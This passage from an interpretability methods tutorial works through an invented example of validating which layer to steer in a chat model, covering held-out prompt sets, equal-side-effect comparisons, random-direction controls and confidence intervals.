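Kramár and colleagues give a real example of the same effect, with random starting points instead of layers. They trained each type of probe from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with a typical starting point, this lowered the test error by a median of only 0.003. The starting point with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they kept. Reporting that one would have made the probes look better without giving anyone a way to find such a probe in advance.

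### Validating a layer in a hypothetical model

This example applies a full validation procedure to an invented 32-layer chat model. A researcher wants the model to correct users' false claims more often and plans to add a mean difference to h_next at one layer. Without steering, the model corrects 40% of the false claims.

The researcher divides 600 prompts into three sets of 200, one for extracting the vectors, one for selecting the layer, and one for reporting the result. All prompts on the same topic go into the same set. Selecting the layer on new prompts reveals vectors that fit only the examples they were extracted from, and reporting the result on a third set reveals the inflation calculated above.

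Next, the researcher adjusts the strength at each layer until every edit causes the same side effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did when comparing directions. Without this adjustment, a layer could score best only because the edit there disturbs the model more. The researcher then tests all 32 layers on the selection set. At the most promising layers, the researcher also tests random directions with the same side effect. The table shows results for six layers, both from this sweep and from an earlier one that set the edit strength to the same fraction of the activation norm at every layer.

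| Layer | Same share of the norm | Same side effect | Random directions, same side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 45% | 41% |
| 13 | 58% | 59% | 41% |
| 14 | 61% | 62% | 42% |
| 15 | 60% | 60% | 41% |
| 20 | 68% | 53% | 42% |
| 27 | 55% | 57% | 54% |

Layer 20 came first in the earlier sweep but falls to 53% when the layers are compared at equal side effects. Layer 27 still reaches 57%, but random directions reach 54% there, so little of its gain comes from the vector itself.

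Confidence intervals help prevent another mistake, treating the highest score as proof of a single best layer. With 200 prompts, each score has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Comparing layers on the same prompts is more precise. Suppose layers 13 and 14 give different outcomes on 30 of the 200 prompts, with layer 14 succeeding on 18 of them and layer 13 on the other 12. Layer 14 then scores 3 points higher, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 8 points, so either layer could be better.

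The researcher chooses layer 14 because the neighbouring layers score almost as well. A score much higher than those of the layers on both sides can be due to noise or a hook on the wrong module, and checking the neighbours catches both. An isolated result can also be real, like the drop at two late layers in Sinii and colleagues' experiment, so it is worth repeating the test on new prompts before dismissing it.

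On the reporting set, steering at layer 14 succeeds on 57% of prompts (interval 50% to 64%), while the unsteered model succeeds on 41%. The gain is 16 points, down from 22 during selection. The researcher reports the 16-point gain and keeps layer 14 even if layer 13 does better on these prompts, because switching would turn the reporting set into a second selection set.

Testing on a second dataset shows whether a result depends on the wording or topics of the first. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) uses a strict form of this test for safety probes, training on six benchmarks and testing on a seventh. In the example, the gain at layer 14 falls to 4 points on a set of medical claims. Adding a new vector, made from separate medical examples, at the same layer brings the gain back to 15 points, so the layer carries over to the new topic even though the original vector doesn't.

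Testing a second model guards against treating one model's best layer as a general rule. The researcher should repeat the sweep on the second model instead of copying layer 14, since Raj's best layers for Qwen2.5 were much deeper than those for Llama 2. If its best layer is at a similar relative depth, that is some evidence for a rule, though two models are too few to establish one.

The same procedure works for a probe, but without the side-effect step and with control tasks instead of random directions. For both probing and steering, the report should name the exact site as well as the layer. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) specifies the residual stream before the layer's normalisation, which makes clear that the probe reads h rather than the LN1 output.
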